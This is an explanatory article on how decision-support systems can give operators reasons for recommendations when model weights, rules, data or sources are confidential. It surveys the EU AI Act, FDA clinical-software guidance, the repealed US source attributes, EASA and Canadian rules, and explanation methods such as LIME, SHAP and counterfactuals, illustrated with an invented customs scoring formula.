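# Explaining AI Recommendations to Operators When the Rules or Data Are Confidential

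## Recommendations, the people who act on them, and what may be secret

A decision-support system is software that recommends an action, or calculates a score, and leaves the decision to a person. Customs administrations use such systems to choose which shipments to open, child-protection agencies use them to sort reports of abuse, and hospitals use them to suggest diagnoses. The operator is the person who receives the recommendation and decides whether to act on it. An operator given only a recommendation has little basis for judging it, so designers try to supply reasons as well. This is harder when the reasons depend on confidential material, such as a company's model, another person's records, or an informant's report.

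Inspectors were acting on computer recommendations before modern AI. *Customs Automation*, a report by the US Congress's audit office (GAO), examined a cargo system that handled over 7 million import entries in fiscal year 1988 and the first quarter of 1989 and recommended some of them for intensive examination. Inspectors examined 14 per cent of the entries. Of the 980,000 shipments they inspected, 43.5 per cent met the system's risk criteria, and 31.9 per cent were inspected because inspectors overrode its recommendation. Operators may have very little time to make such judgements. Lithuanian customs analysts get up to 30 minutes to review X-ray images of a whole train, which can have around 60 wagons, according to the WTO's *Smarter Screening*. Software flags possible anomalies, and the analysts choose which wagons need a closer look. With 60 wagons, they have about half a minute for each,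 which is too little time to read a long explanation.

### From data to decision

A field trial in one Colorado county shows each step between the data and the person affected. Teams of social workers in the county must decide, often within minutes, which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) studied the effect of giving the teams a computer-generated risk score for some of their cases.

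The designers fitted a statistical model to about 500,000 records of earlier reports, from 2010 to 2014. The model is a formula that combines many inputs into one probability, the chance that the agency would remove the child from home within two years. The several hundred candidate inputs covered mainly the household's past contact with child protection, along with demographics other than race, ethnicity and disability. They did not include the new allegation, so the workers always had information that the model did not use.

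The software converted each probability into a score from 1 to 20. The screen showed every child's score, with the highest in the household most prominent, and gave the probability in a corner. A score of 1 meant a probability under 0.5 per cent, a 15 meant 14 per cent, and a 20 meant 48 per cent. The teams seem to have discussed only the score. They knew which inputs went into the model and what it predicted, but the tool did not show them why a particular score was high or low. Each team of about five people discussed the case until they agreed. Teams sent an investigator in roughly 30 per cent of cases, and families in the rest often never learned that anyone had reported them.

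Many systems add a threshold, a score at which the recommendation changes, though the Colorado teams had none. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania, which uses a similar tool, made investigation the default for the highest scores. Staff followed that default in 61 per cent of cases between December 2016 and November 2018, according to the county's *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019). A threshold can depend on staffing as well as risk. Under the EU's customs rules, national authorities may cut the number of recommended checks to what their staff can manage. The European Court of Auditors' *Customs controls* (2021) found that this practice differs between countries. A score above the threshold can therefore indicate a different level of risk in a well-staffed port than in a busy one.

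### An invented customs system

A small invented system makes these parts easier to see. It scores each shipment on three inputs and recommends inspection at 6 points or more:

score = 3 × (new importer) + 2 × (flagged route) + 0.5 × (value shortfall)

The first two inputs are 1 for yes and 0 for no. The value shortfall is how far the declared value falls below a benchmark for similar goods, in tens of per cent, so 40 per cent below counts as 4. All three inputs are realistic. The American system of the 1980s also singled out first-time importers, and *GraphFC* (2023), a paper on detecting customs fraud, describes undervaluation as the most common type of fraud.

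One shipment has a new importer, a flagged route and a declared value 40 per cent below the benchmark.

| Input | Weight | This shipment | Points | Average shipment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New importer | 3 | 1 | 3 | 0.2 |
| Flagged route | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0.1 |
| Value shortfall (tens of per cent) | 0.5 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Score | | | 7 | 1.3 |

The shipment scores 7, so the system recommends inspection. The averages mean that one shipment in five has a new importer, one in ten travels by a flagged route, and the average declared value is 10 per cent below the benchmark. No single input could have triggered the recommendation on its own. Even goods declared worthless, 100 per cent below the benchmark, would get only 5 points for their value.

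### Who needs reasons, and for what

The provider develops and supplies the system, and the deployer uses it and employs the operator. These are separate organisations in Allegheny County. The county's *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* reports that a team led from Auckland University of Technology won the contract to build the tool, which the county's call screeners use. In the invented case, the provider is a software company and the deployer is the customs authority, which employs the customs officer. The affected person is the importer, because the officer's decision is about them. A reviewer is anyone who later checks the decision, whether a supervisor, a regulator or a court.

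These people need reasons for different purposes. The provider uses them to find faults in the model. The customs authority, which is accountable for the results, uses them to decide whether the system suits its ports and where to set the threshold. The officer only needs to judge whether the recommendation is right about this shipment. Suppose the officer knows that the "new" importer is an old firm that has changed its name. If the screen shows only the word "inspect", the officer can't tell whether this matters. If it also shows that 3 of the 7 points came from the importer being new, the officer can work out that the shipment should have scored 4 and let it through.

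*Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023) argues more generally that a recommendation alone neither helps people weigh trade-offs nor lets them understand the machine's decision. According to the European Court of Auditors, the EU's customs guidance expects officers to document and explain every case in which they override a recommended check, which is hard to do if they have never seen the reasons for the check.

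The form the reasons should take depends partly on the operator's expertise. Dhar, Brandl and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Technocratic XAI*, describe operators such as doctors and bankers as people who know their field well but have little technical knowledge, and who need explanations they can use quickly. The form also depends on how closely the operator is involved. *Meaningful XAI Based on User-Centric Design Methodology* (2023) distinguishes the person who must approve each output before anything happens from the person who monitors a running system and can stop it. Someone monitoring the system presumably cares more about a run of odd recommendations than about one shipment.

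Affected people need reasons to spot mistakes and contest them. Mistakes are not rare, at least among those who complain. GAO's *Terrorist Watchlist* (2025) counted 289 travel complaints between December 2021 and September 2023 from US citizens, nationals and permanent residents who were on the government's terrorist watchlist or whom officials had confused with someone on it. In 88 of these cases the government took the person off the list, and another 21 were cases of mistaken identity.

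Reviewers ask whether the decision was lawful and fair, and whether the officer exercised any judgement. None of this requires everyone to see the same information. *Solving the Black Box Problem* (2019) argues, using the example of a bank's loan system, that people in different roles need to know different things. An applicant needs to know how income affects the decision, but not how the software represents it as a variable. The law also gives different roles different duties and rights.

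### Local and global, faithful and plausible

A local explanation covers a single recommendation. For the shipment above, it would list 3 points for a new importer, 2 for a flagged route and 2 for low value, for a total of 7 against a threshold of 6. A global explanation describes how the system behaves in general, which here would mean giving the formula and the threshold. Dhar and colleagues hold that local explanations suit operators and affected people, while global ones suit developers and auditors.

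That is a reasonable default, but operators need some global knowledge too. An officer who knows that the formula leaves out the weight of the goods will know to check the weight. Similarly, the Colorado workers had a global account of the inputs and the prediction but no local account of any score, and they could still see that the model left out the new allegation.

Whatever its scope, an explanation can be convincing without being true. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation plausible if it convinces people and faithful if it reflects how the model reached its output. Suppose the customs authority adds a language model that writes a short note for the officer, and the note reads, "The declared weight looks wrong for these goods." An officer might well believe it, but the formula doesn't use weight, so the note is unfaithful.

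A different note might read, "The declared value is 40 per cent below the benchmark." This is correct, but the low value contributed only 2 of the 7 points and could never have led to an inspection on its own. An officer who relied on this note would go through the invoice and might not think to ask what was wrong with the route.

Cases like the second note are one reason Jacovi and Goldberg reject an all-or-nothing standard of faithfulness. Explanations lose information because they simplify, so in practice they should be judged by whether they are faithful enough for their use. Jacovi and Goldberg are harsher about explanations that persuade without being faithful. They think this may be the worst case when, for example, a judge takes such an explanation to be the model's actual reasoning about whether a defendant will reoffend.

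Better decisions also don't prove that explanations are faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when its answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the answers that come with highlighted words, and their decisions would improve, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the model works.

When a model has three inputs and a published formula, anyone can check a note against the arithmetic, but large language models don't allow such a check. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still treats measuring faithfulness as an open problem, because researchers cannot observe the model's decision process directly and their indirect tests can give different results for different tasks and models. The officer faces a similar difficulty even with a simple model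 if the formula is secret, because without it the officer cannot tell the faithful breakdown from the note about weight.

### What may be secret, and from whom

What people call a "secret algorithm" can include several things to hide. *How to choose an Explainability Method?* (2021) separates three things an explanation may disclose: individual records, the inputs a model uses, or its reasoning. For decision support, it helps to distinguish five. In the customs system, different people might hold them, as follows.

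| What may be secret | In the customs system | Who might know it | Who might not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights (the numbers applied to the inputs) | 3, 2 and 0.5 | Software company | Customs authority, officer, importer |
| Rules and thresholds | Inspection at 6 or more; the list of flagged routes | The authority's risk analysts | Software company, officer, importer |
| Training data | Other firms' past declarations and inspection results | Software company, risk analysts | Officer, importer |
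| Inputs and sources behind one case | The informant's report that led analysts to flag the route | An intelligence service | Software company, officer, importer |
| The fact that someone was flagged | The recommendation to inspect this shipment | Officer | Importer |

The company could publish its weights without exposing the informant. The authority could tell the importer about the inspection and keep the threshold secret. Whether to withhold each item is therefore a separate decision, and the reasons for secrecy also differ.

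Providers usually claim the weights as trade secrets, and *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) notes that such claims also arise when public bodies buy algorithms from private firms. A single model can be partly public and partly secret. Grimon and Mills report that in Colorado the full list of candidate inputs is public, but the fitting method discarded some of them, and an agreement between the designers and the county keeps secret which ones remained.

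Public authorities can keep rules secret too. The EU's common criteria for financial risk in customs are restricted, as is the guidance on applying them. National authorities have to use the criteria when they write risk profiles, but importers can only find out that the criteria exist.

Explanations that reveal training data mostly put third parties at risk. The ICO's *Benefits and risks*, guidance from the UK's data-protection regulator, warns that explaining how a system treated similar people may disclose those people's personal data. Explaining the inputs to a single case can do the same if they concern more than one person. For example, a social worker who explains a high score to a mother by mentioning her partner's record discloses the partner's personal data.

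Sometimes an agency withholds a recommendation from its own officials to protect their independence, rather than to protect a trade secret or a source. In Allegheny County, the call screener sees the risk score, but the investigator who then visits the family does not, and neither does any caseworker. The county's *Summarizing Recent Research on Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* (2024) says the purpose is to keep the score out of later judgements about whether maltreatment occurred.

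Several of these secrets apply when police stop a driver who is on the US terrorist watchlist. The list itself is unclassified but sensitive, and it holds identifying details such as names, birth dates and fingerprints. A separate, classified database holds the damaging information about people linked to international terrorism. According to GAO, police who stop a listed driver for a traffic offence are told to approach with caution and contact the centre that runs the list. They have to act without the evidence behind the listing. The FBI also instructs them not to tell the driver about the listing, because a person who knows of it might change their behaviour or destroy evidence, and because disclosure could reveal how investigators work.

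## What the rules say operators must be told

Police who stop a driver on the US watchlist get instructions without the evidence. Regulators expect operators of many civilian systems to be told more, but most of the rules cover the system in general and say little about individual cases. The European Union's AI Act has the broadest scope, while US rules on clinical software are narrower but call for more information about the individual patient.

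### Which systems the EU's AI Act covers

The Act's main duties apply to "high-risk" systems. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) describes two ways a system can qualify. It can be a product, or a safety component of one, that needs an outside assessment under the product laws listed in the Act's Annex I, as many medical devices do. It can also serve one of the uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, credit scoring or policing.

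According to Arthur Cox's *EU AI Act Commission draft guidelines high-risk AI systems*, a law firm's summary of the draft, a high-risk system stays high-risk even if a person makes the decision, because human involvement cannot change the system's purpose. The Act does not apply to systems that serve only military, defence or national security purposes.

The invented customs system might also be outside the high-risk class because, according to the Act's recitals, systems that customs authorities use for administrative proceedings do not belong in the law-enforcement category. The examples below assume that the system is high-risk.

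### What the provider must tell the deployer

Article 13 requires the provider to make a high-risk system transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The provider must also supply instructions for use that deployers can understand. The European Commission's *Article 13* lists what the instructions must currently contain, though several items apply only "where applicable" or "when appropriate". The table shows the main items, with invented entries for the customs system.

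| Item in the instructions | Qualifier | What the software company might write |
|---|---|---|
| Intended purpose | None | Choosing shipments for physical inspection |
| Accuracy, and what could change it | None | 30 in 100 recommended shipments break a rule; fewer when benchmark prices are out of date |
| Foreseeable risks to health, safety or rights | None | Honest new importers face more inspections |
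| Human oversight measures, including technical aids to interpretation | None | An override button, and a chart of past results by score |
| The system's ability to provide information that explains its output | Where applicable | The screen can show the points for each input |
| Performance for particular groups | When appropriate | Accuracy for small importers |
| Specifications for inputs, or other relevant information about the data sets | When appropriate | Values must be in euros; past declarations come from three ports |
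| Information for interpreting the output | Where applicable | The system recommends inspection at 6 points |

The items an operator would most want are qualified by "where applicable", which the Act does not define. A provider could read the phrase narrowly and argue that a system with no explanation function has none to describe. But the general duty to make the output interpretable has no such exception, although the Act asks only for "an appropriate type and degree" of transparency. The item on human oversight is also unqualified, and it includes technical aids to interpretation.

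So the provider probably has to give operators some way to interpret the output, but it need not be a local explanation. The software company could publish the share of shipments at each score that turned out to break a rule. The officer would then know how often shipments that scored 7 broke a rule, without learning that 3 of this shipment's points came from the importer being new.

### What the overseer must be able to do

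Article 13 concerns what the deployer receives. Article 14 concerns the people who oversee the system. The European Commission's *Article 14* lists five things that the provider must enable them to do, "as appropriate and proportionate":

- understand the system's capacities and limitations, and monitor it well enough to notice faults
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too readily on a machine's output
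- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output in any particular situation
- interrupt the system, for example with a stop button.

The provider can build measures for this into the system where that is technically feasible, or specify measures for the deployer to carry out.

Some duties on the list are weaker than they first appear. Automation bias leads to overreliance, which means accepting a wrong recommendation, but the article requires only that overseers can remain aware of the tendency. A short warning in a training course might be enough. The duty on interpretation takes account of "the interpretation tools and methods available", so it is probably less strict for models that researchers cannot yet explain well.

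The rules more firmly establish the power to override, but an officer who can't see the reasons for a recommendation may not know when to override it, as with the importer that had changed its name.

Remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a list, has a stricter rule. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. EU or national law can waive the second check as disproportionate for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

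### What the deployer must do

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires a deployer to follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The deployer must monitor the system and suspend use if it has reason to think the system presents a risk. It must keep any automatic logs it controls for at least six months. If it controls the input data, it must ensure the data are relevant and sufficiently representative. For the customs authority, this might mean removing routes from the flagged list once the reason for flagging them no longer applies.

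These articles protect only the people assigned to oversight. If the authority gives that job to a supervisor who watches the weekly figures, the officer at the screen would have no clear entitlement to anything. Article 26 also contains no express duty to pass the provider's instructions on to operators, though it would be hard to train an overseer without them.

Deployers must send providers relevant information about how a system performs, but law-enforcement agencies need not include sensitive operational data. A police force could report that a tool often fails on one kind of case without describing the investigations in which it failed.

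Under Article 26, the deployer must also tell affected people that it uses an Annex III system to make, or help make, decisions about them. Their own claims to an explanation rest on Article 86 and the GDPR, the EU's data-protection law. Article 78 governs how regulators protect the confidential material they obtain.

### Dates, guidelines and standards

None of these three articles applies yet. *Article 14* on artificialintelligenceact.eu gives the start dates as 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and 2 August 2028 for Annex I products. The July 2026 amendment postponed these dates from 2 August 2026 and 2 August 2027, respectively, but did not change the wording of Articles 13 and 14.

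The delay is partly due to harmonised standards, which are technical standards that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. A provider that follows one can presume it meets the matching legal requirement. William Fry's *EU publishes draft guidelines on classification of high-risk AI systems*, another law firm's analysis, reports that the Commission tied the new dates to the readiness of these standards, among other things. The firm thinks this is an honest recognition that the means to enforce the rules are not yet in place.

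Official guidance is also behind. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (19 May 2026) cover only whether a system is high-risk. In the part on general principles, the Commission promises later guidelines on the requirements and on the duties of providers and deployers. Until those guidelines or the standards settle the matter, a provider has to decide for itself what "sufficiently transparent" means and when an explanation is "applicable".

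### The American test for clinical software

US law instead exempts some software that advises clinicians from regulation as a medical device. To qualify under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, the software must meet four criteria. It must not analyse medical images or signals, such as a heart trace. It must work with medical information and support or provide recommendations to a health professional. The provider must also intend the professional to be able to "independently review the basis" of each recommendation, so that the professional does not rely primarily on the recommendation itself.

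The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explains how it interprets these criteria in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). According to Faruq and Deoras (2026), in *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, the FDA issued the current version on 6 January 2026 and reissued it on 29 January, and the previous version dates from September 2022. Although the criteria are law, the guidance isn't binding, so a provider may find another way to let clinicians review the basis for a recommendation.

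FDA recommends four kinds of information for the fourth criterion:

- the purpose of the software, its intended users and the patients it is for
- the medical information it needs as input, why each input matters, and how to obtain it
- a plain-language account of how the developers built and validated the algorithm, including the data they relied on and the results of clinical studies
- information about the particular patient, including anything missing or unexpected in the data.

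Only the last of these is about an individual case. FDA adds that clinicians benefit from seeing how the software applied its logic to the patient, for example by matching the patient's record to the criteria in a practice guideline. This is close to a local explanation, and the AI Act has no provision this specific.

In one of FDA's examples, software takes the age and average daily step count of a patient with chronic lung disease and lists options for the clinician to consider, such as an office visit or a chest scan. The screen shows both inputs, the date of the measurement, and a summary of how the algorithm uses the inputs. It also compares the patient's averages over time with those of similar people in the underlying database. Finally, it lists limitations such as days with no step count, which might make a healthy patient look inactive.

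FDA does not think software for a critical, time-sensitive decision can meet the fourth criterion, because the clinician is unlikely to have time to review the basis for its recommendation. It also thinks urgency makes automation bias worse. Software that estimates a patient's future risk of heart disease from a few routine measurements can avoid active regulation, but the same software predicting an event in the next 24 hours cannot. Faruq and Deoras explain that an alarm for sepsis or stroke is also a device. By this reasoning, even a good explanation would do little for the Lithuanian customs analysts, who have half a minute for each wagon.

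Software that fails the test can still be sold, but as a device under FDA's oversight. The guidance does not set out what users of such a device must be told. A provider unwilling to reveal the basis of its recommendations can therefore accept closer regulation instead.

### When the clinical logic is proprietary

FDA makes no exception for complex software or trade secrets. The provider should give clinicians adequate background on the underlying sources, in plain language, even if the product is proprietary. How this applies to a trade secret depends on which part of the product is secret.

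The formula can probably stay confidential. FDA asks for a summary of the general approach, such as expert opinion, statistical modelling or machine learning, and says the summary "could include" the logic. In the lung-disease example, the clinician can judge the list of options from two inputs and a comparison group without knowing how heavily the software weights age.

Inputs are harder to keep confidential. FDA expects the provider to identify the inputs behind a recommendation and to leave out nothing material. The Colorado child-protection tool would probably not meet this expectation if it were a clinical product, because its designers and the county keep secret which candidate inputs the final model uses.

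Providers have complained about the criterion for years. FDA Law Blog's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (2026) describes the disclosures in the 2022 version as "virtually impossible to meet" and says it was unclear how to let a clinician check an output without revealing proprietary information. Covington's *5 key takeaways from FDA's revised clinical decision support (CDS) software guidance* (2026) finds a gap in the current version too. FDA expects recommendations to draw on well-understood and accepted sources but does not address tools that rely instead on proprietary algorithms or novel data.

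That gap seems real. A provider whose software applies a published guideline can name the guideline, and the clinician can read it. If the recommendation comes only from a secret model with several hundred inputs, the clinician can check each fact about the patient but not how the model combined them. Validation results help by showing how often the model was right on similar patients, though they don't show whether it is right about this one.

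### The source attributes and their repeal

A second US rule was repealed less than two years after it became mandatory. It required certified software for electronic health records to carry a kind of label, often called a model card, for any predictive tool it offered, such as a score for the risk of readmission. The items on the label were called "source attributes".

The *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) from HIMSS, a health technology association, gives 31 December 2024 as the deadline for providing these attributes. End users had to be able to see a plain-language description directly, by drilling down or through a link. The attributes included the tool's developer and funder, its intended and out-of-scope uses, a description of the training and test data, and whether the tool used particular demographic or social data. There were 31 in all, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed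 when the label comes off?* (2026), and the others covered known risks, validation, performance and monitoring plans. All of this information was global, so a clinician could not learn from it why a particular patient had a high score.

ONC, the office that runs the certification programme, proposed abolishing the attributes in December 2025. Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability* reports that ONC cited a lack of demonstrated clinical utility. Landi (2026), in *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification requirements*, describes the final rule of October 2026 as much less sweeping than the proposal. ONC had proposed removing 34 of the programme's 60 criteria but removed 14. The final rule still abolished the attributes, along with the duty on developers to manage the risks of their predictive tools. The repeal takes effect on 28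 December 2026.

According to Nonalgorithmic, ONC justified the removal by arguing that clinicians rarely opened the labels during care, that compliance discouraged investment, and that the safety of algorithms was a matter for FDA and the federal rule against discrimination. A large majority of commenters on the proposal opposed it. Some replied that the labels' main readers were hospital governance, purchasing and safety teams.

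Both sides may be right about who read the label. A nurse in the middle of a shift has little use for a description of training data, but a hospital needs one when deciding whether to buy the tool. ONC's evidence shows that the label was a poor way to inform operators, but that is a weak reason to withdraw it from deployers. Deployers can still ask for the same information in their purchase contracts, though a small hospital may have little power to insist.

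Nonalgorithmic uses a Medicare pilot to illustrate the value of knowing who pays for a tool. In the pilot, companies use AI to help decide whether to approve treatment in advance, and their pay depends partly on the savings from denials. In Texas, the AI approved 62 per cent of requests and human clinical review raised the figure to 84 per cent, so reviewers reversed more than half of the AI's refusals to approve. A reviewer who knows about this payment arrangement has an extra reason to check a refusal carefully.

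Nonalgorithmic also argues that the discrimination rule is now the only federal minimum standard for the many tools outside FDA's device review. This slightly overstates the loss, since clinical decision-support software can stay outside device review only if clinicians can review the basis of its recommendations. But the provider initially decides for itself whether its software meets that condition, and hospitals no longer have a standard label to check that decision against.

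### Aviation and the Canadian government

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is more specific about the explanation itself. Its non-binding 2024 concept paper on machine learning sets objectives for companies seeking approval for tools that assist pilots, air traffic controllers and other end users. Companies should identify which outputs need explaining and design the explanations so that users can judge whether an output is appropriate. The level of detail should suit the task and the user's expertise, and users should be able to ask for more. Companies should also ensure that explanations are valid, which comes close to requiring faithfulness.

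FDA treats a lack of time as a reason to regulate the software as a device, whereas EASA asks the designer to time the explanation to suit the urgency of the situation. For example, a pilot might get a short reason during an approach and the full explanation after landing.

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making applies to federal departments and covers systems that assist officials as well as ones that replace them. Departments rate each system from level I to level IV by its likely impact. The 2019 version of the directive, since amended, requires departments to train employees to review, explain and oversee the system. Level II systems require documentation on how the system works, and level III systems also require training courses. At levels III and IV, a person must make the final decision. The right to an explanation belongs to the person affected, not the official, but an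 official can hardly explain a refusal without knowing the reasons for it.

The directive also requires departments to release custom source code that the government owns, unless the code processes data classified as Secret, Top Secret or Protected C, or access-to-information law exempts it from disclosure. When a department uses proprietary software, it must keep a copy of every version, and the government must retain the right to examine and test the software for an audit, an investigation or a court case, with safeguards against unauthorised disclosure. This right helps auditors and courts but does not directly help the official using the system.

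### What can stay secret

None of these regimes requires anyone to give operators source code or model weights. Canada comes closest, but it requires code to be released generally rather than to operators specifically, and only if the government owns it. The customs officer could not use any of these rules to demand the numbers 3, 2 and 0.5.

The rules are less clear about thresholds. An officer can't easily interpret a score of 7 without knowing that the system recommends inspection at 6, so a deployer that hides the threshold from its officers may have trouble showing that they can interpret the output. The rules require descriptions of training data but never the records themselves. They don't specify what to tell an operator when one of the inputs is based on an informant's report.

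Neither the AI Act nor FDA's guidance expressly calls for a measure of confidence in each recommendation, such as the probability in the corner of the Colorado screen. The accuracy figures under Article 13 describe the system as a whole. FDA's advice to show what is unknown about a patient serves part of the same purpose. EASA goes further in its paper and expects end users to be trained in what to do when the system detects low confidence in its output.

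The final column below lists only provisions from EASA's paper and the Canadian directive that go beyond the other three regimes.

| Item | EU AI Act, high-risk systems (from December 2027) | FDA guidance (recommended, for exempt software) | US source attributes (until 28 December 2026) | Additions from EASA and Canada |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Required, to the deployer | Yes | Required | |
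| Accuracy | Required, to the deployer | Yes, as validation results | Required | |
| Limits | Required; overseers must be able to understand them | Yes | Required | |
| Inputs used | When appropriate | Yes | In part | |
| Reasons for this case | Not expressly; the output must be interpretable | Yes, as patient-specific information | No | EASA: yes, where the task needs them |
| Confidence in this case | Not expressly | In part, as missing or unexpected data | No | EASA: training on low-confidence outputs |
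| Right to override | Required, for overseers | Implied, since the clinician must not rely primarily on the software | No | Canada: a person makes the final decision at levels III and IV |
| Source code or weights | No | No | No | Canada: general release of government-owned code, with exceptions |

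## How the reasons for one recommendation are produced

None of these rules prescribes a method for explaining why a system made a particular recommendation. The most direct approach is to build a model simple enough for the operator to follow. The provider can also keep a complex model and add a second program that estimates how much each input mattered or searches for a change to the inputs that would have reversed the recommendation. Some systems show similar past cases or a confidence estimate, and language models are increasingly used to write the reasons in prose.

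### Models that operators can read

In a points system like the invented customs score, the points added to get the score also explain it. This breakdown is faithful because none of it is estimated.

A rule list can express the same system in another form. The software works down the list and applies the first rule that fits:

1. New importer, flagged route, and value at least 20 per cent below the benchmark: inspect.
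2. New importer, and value at least 60 per cent below: inspect.
3. Flagged route, and value at least 80 per cent below: inspect.
4. Anything else: no inspection.

These rules pick out exactly the same shipments as the formula. A small decision tree that tests the importer, the route and the value in turn would too. For the example shipment, the officer would learn that rule 1 applied, and therefore that the recommendation depended on all three facts. Unlike a score of 7 against a threshold of 6, the rule doesn't show how close the case was.

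Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) point out in *Why Should I Trust You?* that nobody can follow a linear model in which hundreds or thousands of inputs matter, even if they can see every weight. The inputs also have to mean something to the operator. A points system based on the brightness of each pixel in an X-ray image would use simple arithmetic, but it would be useless to a customs analyst.

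### LIME

Ribeiro and colleagues designed LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) for models that people can't read. The method doesn't need access to the model's weights, only the ability to run the model on new inputs. It has five steps:

1. Create many variants of the case by removing or changing some of its inputs.
2. Run the model on each variant and record the output.
3. Give more weight to the variants that most resemble the original case.
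4. Fit a simple linear formula to the weighted results, using only a few inputs.
5. Show the operator the weights in that formula.

LIME chooses the simple model g that minimises L(f, g, π) + Ω(g), where f is the original model, L measures how badly g matches f on the variants, π weights the variants by similarity, and Ω penalises complexity in g. With 5,000 variants, a laptop in 2016 took under three seconds to explain a prediction from a model made of 1,000 decision trees. Explaining one prediction from a large image network took about ten minutes.

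Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME on a program that sorted newsgroup messages by whether they were about Christianity or atheism. The program was right on 94 per cent of test messages, but LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host". "Posting" appeared in 22 per cent of the training messages, and 99 per cent of those were about atheism. Because it relied on such words, the program would have been useless elsewhere, despite its high accuracy on the test messages.

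The weights depend on which variants the method tries. Suppose LIME explains the customs system's yes-or-no recommendation using variants with declared values 30 to 50 per cent below the benchmark. Within that range the value never changes the recommendation, so its weight is zero. If the variants run from 0 to 50 per cent below, the value can change the recommendation, so it gets some weight. The officer would see two different explanations of the same recommendation without either containing a mistake.

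The variants are also random, so a second run can give different weights. Ribeiro and colleagues considered the method fairly robust to this because distant variants count for less. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) disputes that and treats the sampling as a source of uncertainty that users should not overlook. A straight-line formula may also fit badly if the model behaves irregularly even close to the case. Ribeiro and colleagues note that software can measure and report how well the formula fits the variants, which would at least warn the officer about a poor explanation.

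### Shapley values

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payout fairly among players who earned it together. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) adapts them to prediction models under the name SHAP. The inputs are the players, and the payout is the difference between the model's score for one case and its average score.

The method reveals the inputs one at a time and records how much each one changes the expected score. Because the order can matter, it averages over every possible order. For input i out of n inputs, the attribution is

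φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

The sum covers every set S of inputs other than i, |S| is the number of inputs in S, and v(S) is the expected score when only the inputs in S are known. The first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before i.

For a linear score with inputs treated as independent, the order makes no difference. Each attribution is then the weight × (value − average):

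- new importer: 3 × (1 − 0.2) = 2.4
- flagged route: 2 × (1 − 0.1) = 1.8
- value shortfall: 0.5 × (4 − 1) = 1.5

The average shipment scores 1.3, and 1.3 + 2.4 + 1.8 + 1.5 = 7. Lundberg and Lee's printed formula uses the linear model's constant, which would be 0 here, as the baseline, but that is correct only when every input averages zero.

The attributions always add up in this way, which *Generating Counterfactual and Contrastive Explanations using SHAP* (2019) presents as SHAP's main advantage over LIME. Lundberg and Lee prove that only Shapley values satisfy this condition and two others: an absent input gets no credit, and an input's attribution never falls when the model changes to rely on it more. LIME's usual settings break at least one of these conditions, so SHAP and LIME can give different attributions for the same case.

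Uniqueness doesn't settle how to set up the calculation, however. The table applies the same formula to the example shipment in four ways.

| What the calculation assumes | New importer | Flagged route | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explain the score; inputs independent | 2.4 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| Explain the score; flagged routes carry only new importers' goods | 1.6 | 2.6 | 1.5 |
| Explain the yes-or-no result; compare with a known importer on an ordinary route, value 10 per cent below | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
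| The same, but with the comparison shipment's value 20 per cent below | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |

In the second row, a flagged route is evidence that the importer is new, so some of the importer's credit shifts to the route, which becomes the main reason even though the formula for the score hasn't changed. Lundberg and Lee's definition accounts for such connections, and treating the inputs as independent is a shortcut for computing it. In the last two rows, a small change in the comparison shipment removes the declared value from the explanation. An officer would need to know which calculation the software used, but few screens have room to show this.

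Providers take shortcuts because the full calculation is slow. Three inputs have eight possible subsets, and each extra input doubles that number. *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (2022) notes that the exact calculation is NP-hard, which means no known method stays fast for every model as the number of inputs grows. Quick methods exist for particular kinds of model, such as sets of decision trees.

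Operators can also mistake attributions for causes. In *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026), Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens trained a model on German loan records from the 1970s. The model treated a "critical" credit history as a point in the applicant's favour. The attribution correctly described the model, but a bank officer shouldn't conclude that a troubled history makes people repay. The pattern may only reflect which applicants banks accepted at the time. In the customs case, the route's attribution of 1.8 doesn't show that the route causes smuggling, or that sending the goods by another route would make them safer.

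### Counterfactual search

A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have led to a different recommendation. To produce one, software finds the input x′ that is closest to the actual case x and would not lead the system to recommend inspection. It does this by minimising the distance d(x, x′) subject to score(x′) < 6.

If the importer and route stay the same, the example shipment's score is 5 + 0.5v, where v is the value shortfall in tens of per cent. The score falls below 6 when v is less than 2, so the system would not have recommended inspection if the declared value had been less than 20 per cent below the benchmark.

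That is easy to understand and to check against the invoice. It leaves out that a known importer or an ordinary route would also have been enough on its own, lowering the score to 4 or 5 respectively. The provider's measure of distance determines which change the officer sees, and there is no obvious way to compare a different route with a higher price. A search may also find a combination that never occurs in practice, unless the provider limits the search to realistic cases.

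Fixing the problem identified in a true explanation may not change the outcome. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026), by Arunkumar V, gives the example of a family applying for public housing in the United States. The family had assets above the limit and owned a suitable home, and either fact alone disqualified it. A language model's explanation included only the excess assets. The family could have brought its assets under the limit, reapplied and been refused again.

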